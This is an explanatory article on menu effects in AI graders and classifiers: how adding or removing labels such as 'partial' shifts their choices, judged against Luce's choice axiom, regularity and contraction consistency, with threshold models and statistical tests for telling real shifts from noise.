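# Menu effects and the independence of irrelevant alternatives in AI graders' and classifiers' label choices

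## What is a menu effect in label choice, and which rules does it break?

A menu effect in label choice is a change in how a system chooses among its existing labels when someone adds another label or removes one. For example, suppose an AI system grades written answers as "pass" or "fail", and it marks a certain answer "fail". Its operator then adds "partial" between the two labels and runs the same answer again, and the system marks it "pass". A change from "fail" to "partial" would not be surprising, since the new label may fit better, but a change from "fail" to "pass" is odd because both labels were available the first time and the answer has not changed.

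The case is invented, but anyone can run the same test on a system that picks from a list. The label set, or menu, is the list of labels available in a question. An intermediate label is one whose meaning lies between two others on the list, as "partial" does between "pass" and "fail"; "neutral", "tie" and "unsure" are often intermediate labels too. A reversal occurs when an item moves from one original label to another after a new label is added. Economists and psychologists have worked out rules for which changes of this kind are consistent when people choose among goods, and these rules differ considerably in which changes they allow.

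### Systems that choose from a list

Graders, or judges, are AI models that score, label or compare the outputs of other systems. Many work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In HealthBench, one of the examples in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model grades medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Other graders compare two answers and either pick the better one or choose the intermediate label, "tie".

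A classifier sorts texts into categories, for instance a bank's customer messages by what the customer wants. In a conventional classifier, the engineers fix the label set when they train the model. A direct-decision model takes the list of options as input, along with a text and a question, and returns one probability per option without writing a verdict. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged, with two photos attached, and the question of what a support agent should do next. The desired output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information.

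*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial model of this kind, on 15 September 2026, and that a community index already tracks more than 170 decision models. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) stress that the caller writes the option list when making the request, and that other software acts on the probabilities themselves, for instance by passing a case to a person when the highest probability is low. Anyone who edits the list can therefore change a decision without changing the model.

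A self-assessment is a question that a model answers about itself, such as how sure it is of an answer or which statement fits its views. Researchers often borrow these questions and their answer scales from surveys of people. They may then add "unsure" or "neither", or drop an option that doesn't seem to apply.

People add intermediate labels mostly because some items fit none of the existing ones. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes one such case. Its author checked an AI judge's verdicts on 30 parts of answers by hand and agreed with 28. The two disagreements concerned answers with an extra claim attached, which the rubric did not cover, so the author wrote a new verdict for them. In a later round, with different samples and further changes to the rules, the author agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge on only 20 of 30 parts and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22 of 30. Most of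 these disagreements were about whether the new verdict applied. Operators may also add labels to give partial credit or to avoid forcing a judge to choose between two equally good answers.

### Odds, log-odds and nats

The probabilities of the labels on a list sum to one, so an added label's probability must come from the other labels. If "partial" takes 30 percent, "pass" and "fail" together lose 30 points. A fall in either one therefore means little by itself, and the relevant measure is the ratio between them, the odds.

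In the parcel example, the odds of a refund against a replacement are 0.64 / 0.21, or about 3.05 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 1.11 nats. Log-odds of zero mean that two options are equally likely, and doubling the odds always adds 0.69 nats. Suppose the support team adds "offer a voucher" to the list, and the model returns 0.48 for a refund and 0.24 for a replacement. Both probabilities have changed, but the more important change is that the odds have fallen to 2 to 1 and the log-odds to 0.69 nats. The difference in log-odds, −0.42 nats, is the log-odds shift.

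### From Luce's axiom to single choices

The strictest rule comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in the late 1950s. Under his choice axiom every option i has a fixed positive strength v, and the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of all the strength in that set:

P(i | S) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ, with the sum running over every option j in S.

Suppose a grader picks each label with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the available labels. If "fail" has a strength of 3 and "pass" has a strength of 2, the grader picks "fail" with probability 0.60 and "pass" with probability 0.40. Adding "partial" with a strength of 5 doubles the total, so "fail" falls to 0.30 and "pass" to 0.20, while "partial" gets 0.50. The odds of "fail" against "pass" are 3 to 2 in both cases because the shared denominator cancels. This property is called independence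 of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It means that the ratio of two labels' probabilities does not depend on which other labels are available, so the shift in their log-odds when another label is added must be zero.

In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) show that the odds rule and the axiom are equivalent, and write the axiom as a two-step choice. The probability of picking "fail" from the long list equals the probability of picking any short-list label from it, here 0.50, times the probability of picking "fail" from the short list, 0.60. The product is 0.30, as before.

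Kenneth Arrow's condition, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, comes from voting theory. It requires that a group's ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Arrow's condition applies when voters' opinions change but the candidates stay the same, whereas Luce's rule applies when one chooser is given different lists of options.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, point to how engineers use a model's probabilities as a reason to expect software to obey a rule about strengths. Engineers compare a probability with a threshold, log it, and compare it with probabilities from other calls. These uses assume that the probability depends on the text and the label, not on the other labels on the list.

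Many models end by turning scores into probabilities with the softmax, which is Luce's formula with the exponential of each score as the strength. This keeps the odds between two labels fixed only if their scores don't change when other options are added or removed. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) tested Laya, an open direct-decision model in which the options influence one another inside the network before each gets its score. Both groups reject IIA for their models, and in Jev, adding one option typically changed the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest wrong rival by 0.20 to 0.52 nats.

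Psychologists often test a weaker principle that is also called IIA. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) explain in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that this version requires only the order of two options to stay the same, while the ratio of their choice probabilities may change. They find violations of the weaker version more remarkable, because a very slight change in the strength of a preference is enough to violate Luce's version.

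Regularity drops the ratios altogether. It requires only that adding a label never raise the probability of a label already on the list. Luce's rule implies it, as the two-step form makes plain: the probability of "fail" on the long list is its probability on the short list times a number that cannot exceed one. The reverse does not hold. "Partial" could take its whole share from "fail" and leave "pass" untouched, which wrecks the odds and respects regularity. (Rieskamp and colleagues state that IIA and regularity have no logical connection, but they mean the version of IIA that protects only the order.)

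Many graders return a label without probabilities. The relevant rule for them is contraction consistency, which requires a grader that picks a label from a list to pick it again when other labels are removed. Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson (2017), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence*, credit the rule to Herman Chernoff; economists know it as Amartya Sen's property alpha. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, give an example of breaking it. A guest picks apple pie over brownies, then hears that there is also chocolate mousse and asks for the brownies. The grader did the same when it picked "fail" over "pass", then switched to "pass" once "partial" was available. When someone adds a label, a grader that returns a single label follows the rule only if it keeps its old label or moves to the new one.

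A learned system can reverse its ranking of two items when a third is added, just by summing scores. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes networks that give each item its own score plus a bonus for every other item on the list. With the numbers from one of its examples, item a scores 0.7 and item b scores 0.2 when they are the only two items. Adding item d raises b's score by 0.7 and leaves a's unchanged, so b now leads by 0.9 to 0.7. A system that scores each item independently of the others cannot produce this reversal.

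### The rules on a pass/partial/fail scale

Suppose a grader gives "pass" a probability of 0.40 and "fail" a probability of 0.60, and reports the most likely label, which is "fail". The table shows five possible results of adding "partial" as a third label. The numbers are made up to distinguish the rules.

| What happens | Pass / partial / fail | Reported label | Log-odds shift, fail against pass | IIA | Regularity | Contraction consistency |
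|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old labels shrink in proportion | 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.30 | partial | 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| "Partial" wins, mostly at the expense of "fail" | 0.38 / 0.42 / 0.20 | partial | −1.05 | broken | holds | holds |
| "Partial" drains "fail" but does not win | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | pass | −0.88 | broken | holds | broken |
| "Pass" gains and wins | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | pass | −0.92 | broken | broken | broken |
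| "Pass" gains a little, "fail" still leads | 0.45 / 0.05 / 0.50 | fail | −0.30 | broken | broken | holds |

If a grader returns only a label, and always the same label for the same list, moving an item to "partial" breaks none of the rules. The grader has chosen the new label, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two old labels is undefined because both are now zero. If a system returns probabilities, they can show that the same kind of move violates IIA. The item with the largest log-odds shift in the table moved to "partial".

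A reversal always breaks contraction consistency, but it need not break regularity. If adding "partial" takes 35 percentage points from "fail" and none from "pass", "pass" becomes the most likely label while its probability stays at 0.40. So the grader in the opening case may not have become more favourable to "pass"; it may only have split its doubts between "partial" and "fail". The reported grades alone don't show whether this happened or the probability of "pass" rose. The two rules are equivalent only for a grader without any randomness, whose probabilities are all zero or one.

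Counting changed grades also misses some violations. If "pass" climbs from 0.40 to 0.45 and "fail" still leads, two rules are broken but the reported grade stays the same. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar case from a self-assessment in which language models answered questions from the World Values Survey. In an illustrative example, a model asked how important family is might give 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". After the researcher removed "not at all important", the option at the far end of the scale, which had drawn very little probability, the figures might be 75 and 15 percent. Putting that option back would raise "very important" by nine percentage points, which breaks regularity, and shift its log-odds against "not very important" by 0.88 nats, even though "very important" is the top answer in both cases.

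### Where people break the rules

IIA is a strong assumption even for people, as Rajput and colleagues remark, and the classic counterexample is nearly as old as the axiom. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a listener choosing between a recording of Debussy's quartet and one of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) quote his numbers in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*. The listener picks Debussy with probability 3/5. A second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, does equally well against Debussy, and the listener is indifferent between the two Beethovens. Luce's formula then assigns the three recordings strengths of 3, 2 and 2, so when all three are available, Debussy's probability falls to 3/7. Adding a second version of the same symphony has made the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. Intuitively,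 Debussy should stay at 3/5 and each Beethoven should get 1/5.

Transport economists use buses to make the same point. Suppose a commuter is as likely to drive as to take the blue bus, and the company adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's formula, the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the commuter instead drives as often as before and splits the other journeys equally between the buses, the odds of driving against taking the blue bus double, which breaks IIA by 0.69 nats. Regularity still holds, because neither original option has become more likely.

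Near-duplicates are the extreme case of what the psychologist Amos Tversky called the similarity effect, in which a new option takes share mainly from the options that resemble it. He explained it as elimination by aspects, in which people consider one feature at a time and discard the options that lack it. Commuters who think first of convenience take the car, while those who think first of the environment are split between two buses. The effect violates IIA but not regularity, and it can change which option people choose most often. In Rieskamp and colleagues' example, Beethoven starts slightly ahead, the second recording divides his share, and Debussy becomes the favourite. If only the favourite is considered, this violates contraction consistency. The same pattern occurs when "partial" takes share from "fail" and leaves "pass" as the most common label.

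The attraction effect is harder to explain away. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described it in 1982, using decoys that are clearly worse than one of the original options but not clearly worse than the other. Kruis and colleagues recount a later experiment in which Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered one group a choice between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36 percent took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2 percent chose it, but 46 percent took the nice pen. Adding an option increased the share of people who chose one of the original options, so both regularity and IIA fail. Contraction consistency does not fail at the level of the group, because the money was still the most common choice, at 52 percent.

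In the compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, an option gains on a rival when a new extreme option puts it in the middle. Buyers in one experiment split evenly between a cheap, low-quality camera and a mid-priced one. When an expensive, high-quality camera was added, about half still chose the mid-priced one, and the rest divided between the cheap and the expensive. The odds between the two original cameras changed, which violates IIA, but neither gained share, so regularity holds. If the cheap camera had led narrowly at first, the mid-priced one would have overtaken it, violating contraction consistency too. In grading, adding "excellent" to a pass/fail scale similarly makes "pass" the compromise, but adding "partial" is different because the new label is itself the middle option.

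No single theory explains all of this behaviour. Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects cannot produce the compromise effect, and that the theory Tversky and Simonson built for compromise cannot produce the similarity effect. A menu effect in a grader may likewise have more than one cause.

Not everyone accepts that breaking these rules is a fault. Sen described a modest guest who won't take the largest slice of cake, so the slice he chooses depends on what else is on the plate. Brandt and Harrenstein answer that the guest is arguably choosing between pairs, each made up of a slice and the slices it leaves for others, and that the problem is describing the options in too little detail. The same objection applies to labels, because "pass" may cover a different range of answers once "partial" exists.

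## Is a middle label really an irrelevant alternative?

Under Luce's rule, adding the label "partial" must reduce the probabilities of "pass" and "fail" by the same proportion. But "partial" describes answers near the border between passing and failing, so a sensible grader would use it for those answers and keep the old labels for clear cases. There is no reason to expect this to reduce both old labels' probabilities by the same proportion. A standard statistical model of ordered grades shows how far the odds of "pass" against "fail" can then move.

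### A hidden score with cut points

In an ordered-threshold model, the grader gives each answer a hidden score and reports a label according to where the score falls among fixed cut points. Let the score be x = μ + ε, where μ is the answer's mean score and ε is a random error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two labels the grader needs one cut, c, and it reports "pass" when x lies above c and "fail" otherwise. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then:

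P(fail) = Φ(c − μ)

P(pass) = 1 − Φ(c − μ)

A third label needs a second cut. With a as the lower cut and b as the upper one, the probabilities become:

P(fail) = Φ(a − μ)

P(partial) = Φ(b − μ) − Φ(a − μ)

P(pass) = 1 − Φ(b − μ)

Take an answer with a mean score of 0.5 and a single cut at 0. The grader passes it with probability 0.69 and fails it with probability 0.31, so the log-odds of "pass" against "fail" are 0.81 nats. Now replace the single cut with two, at −0.5 and 0.5. "Pass" falls to 0.50 and "fail" to 0.16, and "partial" gets the remaining 0.34. The log-odds are now 1.15 nats, a shift of 0.34 nats. (It is a coincidence that this matches the probability of "partial".)

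The grader in this example is coherent. It scores the answer exactly as before, with the same amount of error, and the only change is that scores near the old border now get the new label. "Fail" lost nearly half of its probability and "pass" a little over a quarter, because a larger share of the probability of "fail" lay close to the border. The ratio between the two probabilities therefore changed, which violates IIA.

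The middle label pushes each answer's odds further in the direction they already leaned. With the same cuts, an answer with a mean score of 0 shows no shift, one with a mean of 1 shifts by 0.67 nats towards "pass", and one with a mean of −0.5 shifts by 0.34 nats towards "fail". These shifts can cancel in a mixed batch, so the average can be near zero even when almost every answer's odds shift.

The size of the shift also depends on the shape of the error. If the error follows a logistic curve of scale 1 instead of the normal curve, the first example gives a shift of only 0.12 nats. The logistic version is already used in AI evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation early once its estimates are precise enough. The software fits an ordered logistic model to rubric grades from 0 to 10 and has a fallback model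 for cases where the assumption of order is inappropriate.

That fallback matters here because a grader may not treat its labels as steps on one scale. "Partial" fits between "pass" and "fail", but "unsure" is less clear. It may mean that the truth lies in the middle, or that the grader lacks the information to decide, and the second meaning doesn't belong on a scale from false to true. Categories such as a bank's message types have no order at all. A coherent grader with ordered labels could produce shifts as large as the typical ones that Rajput and colleagues found in Jev, but the threshold model does not justify such shifts when the labels are unordered.

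### What a coherent grader still cannot do

On an ordered scale, then, a violation of IIA is weak evidence against a grader. The other two rules hold more reliably. In the first example, the old cut at 0 lies between the new cuts at −0.5 and 0.5. Whenever this is so, Φ(a − μ) cannot exceed Φ(c − μ), so "fail" cannot gain probability. By the same argument, neither can "pass", so regularity holds. This is true for every answer and any shape of error, because a higher cut leaves more of the curve below it.

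The middle label also cannot reverse a grade from pass to fail or from fail to pass, as long as the grader gives the answer the same score both times. A score above the upper cut is also above the old one, so every answer that passes on the long list would have passed on the short one. The only change is that some passes and some failures become "partial".

There is one exception, for graders that report their most likely label. With a symmetric error, "fail" is more likely than "pass" on the short list when the mean score is below the old cut, and on the long list when the mean is below the midpoint of the two new cuts. Because this midpoint can differ from the old cut, the reported label can change from "fail" to "pass" even when the old cut lies between the new ones and neither old label gains probability. For example, suppose the mean score is −0.1 and the old cut is 0, so that "fail"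 leads with 0.54. New cuts at −1 and 0.1 give "fail" 0.18, "partial" 0.40 and "pass" 0.42, so the grader now reports "pass".

Adding a middle label turns some passes into fails if both new cuts lie above the old one. Suppose cuts at 0.3 and 1.0 replace the cut at 0. Every answer with a score between 0 and 0.3 used to pass and now fails, even though the new label was meant to be milder than "fail". If a grader without random error marks a batch of answers whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 11 percent of the batch changes from "pass" to "fail". For a single answer with a mean of 0.5 and the usual random error, the probability of "fail" rises from 0.31 to 0.42, which breaks regularity, while the probability of "pass" drops from 0.69 to 0.31.

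A reversal in a grader with stable scores thus shows that the boundary itself has moved. The same is true of a rise in an old label's probability. In both cases the grader has done more than give a name to the doubtful answers around its old boundary. (A grader whose scores vary from call to call can also carry an answer across the border by chance, so a single changed grade proves little.)

### Can "pass" change its meaning when the list changes?

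The grader may have had a reason to move a boundary, so the move is not necessarily a mistake. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

In one of his examples, a woman has known a man for a few hours. He suggests coffee, and she would rather accept than go home. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana together, she goes home. This breaks contraction consistency, but her choice is reasonable, because she learned from the extra option what kind of man she would be having coffee with.

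*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells this case and an older one that Luce published with Howard Raiffa in 1957, two years before his choice axiom. A diner offered steak or fish orders the fish. The waiter then remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. He trusts only good restaurants to cook steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails.

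A grader that sees only "pass" and "fail" has to guess where a half-right answer belongs, and it might reasonably pass one that gets the main point. Once "partial" is on the list, the grader can infer that "pass" is for answers that are right throughout. An operator who adds a label therefore also gives the grader information about the existing labels, probably without meaning to.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish such cases from those in which the list affects what the chooser wants, not just what the chooser knows. The diner wants a good steak, and he could say so without mentioning the menu. The modest guest won't take the largest slice of cake, and nobody can state that rule without referring to the other slices.

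A grader may follow a rule of this second kind, for instance by dividing the range of quality evenly among the available grades. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. With four grades, the cuts are at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Adding a fifth grade in the middle moves them to 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. An answer at 0.22 then moves from the lowest grade to the second-lowest, and an answer at 0.78 moves from the highest grade to the second-highest. Both changes are reversals, and they occur far from the new grade even though the grader applied the rule perfectly. If the only grades are "pass" and "fail", adding a middle grade replaces the cut at 1/2 with cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, which produces no reversals.

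### How far written definitions help

If Brandt and Harrenstein's reply about the cake were applied to labels, "pass" offered with "partial" would be a different option from "pass" offered without it. In *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, Jullien (2013) quotes Sen, who grants that one could argue this but calls such definitions "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency". Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that if the description of every option includes the whole list it came from, no two lists share an option, and violating contraction consistency becomes logically impossible. Any grader would then satisfy the rule, whatever labels it chose.

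Their own proposal is to decide which lists each option counts as the same on. Two appearances of an option are the same unless they differ in a feature that matters to the chooser. If every appearance counts as the same, the ordinary rule applies, and if none do, any behaviour is acceptable. The useful cases lie in between, where the rule is weaker than the ordinary one but a grader can still break it. Someone has to defend the choice of features, and for graders the obvious choice is the label's written definition. On this view, "pass" is the same label on two lists if its definition is the same on both.

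Suppose a question asks for three facts, "pass" means that all three are right, and "fail" means that at least one is wrong or missing. These definitions cover every possible answer, so adding "partial" requires narrowing at least one of them. If "partial" means that one or two facts are right, "fail" must be narrowed to mean that none are right. The definition of "pass" can stay the same, so "partial" should take answers only from "fail", and exactly the same answers should pass as before. The rubric itself breaks IIA here. But if adding "partial" changes which answers the grader passes, the grader is not applying the definition of "pass".

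The operator could instead leave a gap from the start, with "pass" for three facts and "fail" for none. Both definitions can then stay unchanged when the operator adds "partial". With only the first two labels, an answer with two correct facts fits neither definition, but the grader still has to choose one. It may well choose "fail" at first and "partial" once that label is available. A switch from "fail" to "pass" would be much harder to defend, since the answer fits the definition of "pass" no better than before.

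Many criteria are less exact than a count of facts. If "pass" means "adequate", Sen's argument still largely applies even when the wording stays the same, because the grader relies partly on the neighbouring labels to work out what "adequate" means. Fixed wording also doesn't stop a grader from following rules that depend on the list of labels, such as dividing the scale evenly among them.

Things other than the labels can also change a choice. Jullien imagines a dinner guest who accepts the last apple when the host hands it to him, but the next day leaves the last apple on the plate. His options were the same both times, an apple or nothing. Anyone who tests the effect of a label therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

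The argument that a label's meaning depends on the other labels offered is thus strong for vague labels and weak for exact ones. Even where it holds, it may not help the operator much. A grader may reasonably reinterpret "adequate" when the labels change, but its pass rates from before and after the change no longer measure the same thing.

### Items with more than one defensible label

Vague criteria also leave some items with no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for items on which a rater may consider several labels correct. They study how evaluators check AI judges. Evaluators usually have several people pick one label each, merge the picks into a gold label, and measure how often the judge agrees with it.

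Their model splits a rating into two steps. The rater first forms a response set, which contains every label they would accept. If the form allows only one label, the rater then picks one from the set. Suppose that for one text, 50 percent of raters accept only "yes", 20 percent accept only "no" and 30 percent accept both. If a third of those who accept both pick "yes" when they have to choose, the form records 60 percent "yes" and 40 percent "no".

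If we now add "maybe" and define it as "both answers are defensible", the 30 percent of raters who accept both move there, leaving 50 percent for "yes" and 20 percent for "no". The odds of "yes" over "no" rise from 1.5 to 2.5, a log-odds shift of 0.51 nats, although no rater has changed their mind and both labels have lost raters only to "maybe". IIA would have held only if the raters who accept both had originally split 5 to 2 in favour of "yes", like the raters who accept just one. The threshold model gave the same result, but this argument needs no hidden scale, so it also covers unordered labels if the new label means that several of the others apply.

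Forced choices can also make identical opinions look different. Suppose 50 percent of raters accept only "yes", 20 percent accept only "no", and 30 percent accept both. The share of "yes" answers will be 80 percent if the raters who accept both all pick "yes", but 50 percent if they all pick "no". A judge that accepts the same labels as people will therefore seem to disagree with them if it picks differently when both labels are acceptable.

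Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the fluency of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. They asked each judge to pick one label and also to list every label that could apply, ten times per item. The judges differed widely. On fluency, the estimated chance that a judge that picked the negative label would also list the positive one as possible ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges.

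When the task was to decide which outputs to filter or to estimate how common a property is, judges selected by their agreement with people's forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected by comparing response sets. In one fluency comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a forced-choice measure, although Claude had the lowest bias. Selecting GPT-3.5 Turbo made the error in the estimated proportion of fluent texts 0.28 larger.

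The 31 percent figure is the largest gap, not a typical one. It also depends on an assumption about how often people who picked the negative label would have accepted the positive one too, because the human data contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values for this rate, taken from the judges. The experiment changes how many labels a rater may give but keeps the list of labels the same, so it doesn't directly test a menu effect.

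Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a middle label where possible, "maybe" for single outputs and "tie" for comparisons, provided that it is clearly defined. Otherwise the label is itself ambiguous, because "maybe" could mean that both answers are defensible or that the rater cannot tell. If no clear definition is available, they suggest collecting response sets. A sample of 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings was enough to select judges almost as well as complete data.

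### Four patterns and the rules they break

When the original list has only "pass" and "fail", both labels are neighbours of "partial", so it is hard to tell whether "partial" draws proportionally from all labels or only from its neighbours. A third original label makes the two patterns distinguishable. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.30 for "fail", 0.50 for "pass" and 0.20 for "excellent", and the operator adds "partial" between "fail" and "pass". In the threshold model, "excellent" keeps its 0.20 unless its own cut moves. If "excellent" keeps its share while "partial" takes some from its neighbours, the odds between "excellent" and at least one neighbour must change, which violates IIA. The one pattern in the table that satisfies IIA therefore requires the cut for "excellent" to move.

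| Pattern | Fail / partial / pass / excellent | Rules broken | Cut points that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional draw | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.16 | None | The cut below "excellent" has moved up |
| Draw from neighbours | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.20 | IIA | The old cut between "fail" and "pass" lies between the two new ones |
| One-sided draw | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.20 | IIA; also contraction consistency, if the label that loses share had been narrowly ahead and another old label takes the lead | The old cut now separates "partial" from "pass" |
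| Reversal, from "pass" to "fail" | 0.42 / 0.10 / 0.28 / 0.20 | IIA, contraction consistency and, because "fail" has gained, regularity | Both new cuts lie above the old one |

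## How is a menu effect measured and told apart from noise?

The four patterns above are easy to tell apart because their probabilities are exact. Many real graders return only a label, and some give different answers to the same request. A test for a menu effect therefore has to rule out that the answer changed by chance or because something else in the request changed along with the label set.

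### Running the comparison

The basic test gives a system the same items with two label sets, one of which contains the other:

1. Choose the items, the two lists and the analysis before collecting any answers.
2. Ask about every item once with the short list and once with the long one, and keep every other word of the prompt the same.
3. Vary the order of the labels, so that on both lists each old label comes before the other equally often.
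4. Repeat every request, to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
5. Mix the requests for both lists in random order and use one fixed version of the model.

Comparisons that skip the second step are hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues give the example of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models that raised the number of options from four to ten. Accuracy fell by 16 to 33 percent, but the questions had also become harder, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the longer lists. In their own experiments, the question stays the same and each longer list contains all the options in the shorter ones.

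Label order matters because many models favour certain positions. Inserting "partial" between "pass" and "fail" moves "fail" from second place to third, which could change its probability whatever the new label means. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had models choose between investment portfolios and repeated every question with the portfolios swapped. If a model favours whatever comes first by 0.4 nats and prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y by 0.6 nats, X leads by 1.0 when it comes first and by 0.2 when it comes second. Averaging the two leads cancels the position bias and gives the 0.6 preference for X.

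Three labels can be listed in six orders, and Rajput and colleagues used all six. Some of these orders look strange when the labels form a scale, so a tester might list the scale only forwards and backwards, which still swaps the positions of "pass" and "fail".

The fifth step guards against changes in a hosted model during the test. Rajput and colleagues shuffled the requests from all their experiments together, and their software would have aborted the run if the service had returned another model version. The run stopped for about six hours when their account ran out of credit after 210,505 of 284,463 calls, but because the requests were shuffled, the pause affected all the conditions alike.

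The researchers measured shifts only on contested items, where the correct label and its strongest rival each had a probability of at least 0.05. About a quarter of the items qualified, so the results don't cover shifts on the clear cases. The researchers selected the contested items using a separate run that they did not use for measurement. If a tester selects items because one noisy run put them near even odds, their odds will tend to move away from even in the next run, which can look like a menu effect.

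### Reading the table of old and new labels

Suppose a grader labels 100 answers "pass" or "fail", then labels them again with "partial" as a third option. This table sorts the answers by their old and new labels, using invented numbers.

| | "Pass" now | "Partial" now | "Fail" now | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass" before | 48 | 11 | 1 | 60 |
| "Fail" before | 9 | 12 | 19 | 40 |
| Total now | 57 | 23 | 20 | 100 |

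Ten answers are reversals, nine from "fail" to "pass" and one from "pass" to "fail". The totals don't show these reversals, because "pass" fell from 60 to 57, as it would have if it had only lost three answers to "partial".

The tester needs the repeated runs to judge whether ten reversals is a lot. If two identical runs with the short list disagree on only one answer in 100, chance is an unlikely explanation for ten reversals, but if they disagree on ten, the reversals may all be noise.

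The direction of the reversals can also show whether the grader has become more lenient. Khan and colleagues compare paired results with the exact McNemar test, which here would ignore the 90 answers that kept their label or moved to "partial". If reversals in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2 percent of the time, so the grader has probably become more lenient. A five-to-five split would not suggest greater leniency, but ten reversals would still be far more than the repeats produced.

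To check a partly random grader for regularity failures or log-odds shifts, the tester needs probabilities. If the grader doesn't return any, the tester has to estimate them from repeated labels. Suppose we ask the grader to label one of the nine answers another 40 times with each list. The short list gives 18 passes and 22 fails, and the long list gives 21 passes, 4 partials and 15 fails. The share of "pass" has risen from 45 to 52.5 percent, which looks like a failure of regularity. The log-odds of "pass" against "fail" have risen from −0.20 to 0.34, a shift of 0.54 nats.

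However, neither change is clearly larger than noise. The standard error of the shift, roughly the size of a typical chance error, is the square root of 1/18 + 1/22 + 1/21 + 1/15, or 0.46 nats. The standard error of the change in share is 11 percentage points.

Counting the items where an old label gained probability doesn't help much either. If the grader never uses the new label and nothing else has changed, chance alone will make "pass" gain on about half of the items that show any change. It is safer to find the apparent gains in one set of repeats and check them in another.

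### Why totals mislead

Many evaluations report only totals, such as the number of passes and fails. The ratio between these totals can change a lot even if every item obeys IIA.

Take 100 answers, of which 50 are strong and 50 are weak. The grader passes each strong answer with odds of 9 to 1 and never uses "partial" for it. It passes each weak answer with odds of 1 to 3. When "partial" becomes available, it takes half of the probability for the weak answers, drawing from "pass" and "fail" in proportion. The expected counts are:

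| | Pass / fail, short list | Pass / partial / fail, long list | Pass-to-fail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong answers | 45 / 5 | 45 / 0 / 5 | 9 on both lists |
| 50 weak answers | 12.5 / 37.5 | 6.25 / 25 / 18.75 | 0.33 on both lists |
| All 100 answers | 57.5 / 42.5 | 51.25 / 25 / 23.75 | 1.35, then 2.16 |

The overall log-odds rise by 0.47 nats although the odds of each answer stay exactly the same. This is a selection effect, because only weak answers move to "partial" and strong answers then make up more of those that still get "pass" or "fail". An operator who excludes the partials from the pass rate would see it rise from 57.5 to 68 percent.

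Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, show that mixtures of choosers who all obey IIA can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of choices if different choosers may face different lists. An evaluator who grades one batch of answers with the short list and another batch with the long list may therefore see almost any pattern of labels without a menu effect.

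When both lists are used on the same items, the expected total for "pass" can rise only if the probability of "pass" rises for at least one item. A rise in an old label's total beyond noise is therefore evidence that regularity has failed for at least one item. A change in the ratio of two totals, however, is not evidence against IIA.

### Subtracting the noise

Measuring the shift on each item avoids the problem with totals, but each measured shift contains noise. Averaging the shifts over many items removes most of the noise, but it also lets real shifts in opposite directions cancel. Squaring each shift before averaging prevents this, but squared noise is never negative, so the average comes out too high. Rajput and colleagues correct for this with a statistic they call the squared excess.

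For one item, let Δ be the true difference in log-odds between the long and short lists. Measuring the log-odds adds an independent random error with a mean of zero each time, with variance σ₂² for the two-label list and σ₃² for the three-label list. The measured shift d is Δ plus one error minus the other. When we square it and take the expectation, the cross terms vanish because the errors are independent and have a mean of zero:

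E[d²] = Δ² + σ₂² + σ₃²

To estimate the two variances, the tester runs each list a second time. Two runs with the same list have the same true log-odds, so the difference between them, n, contains only the two errors:

E[n₂²] = 2σ₂² and E[n₃²] = 2σ₃²

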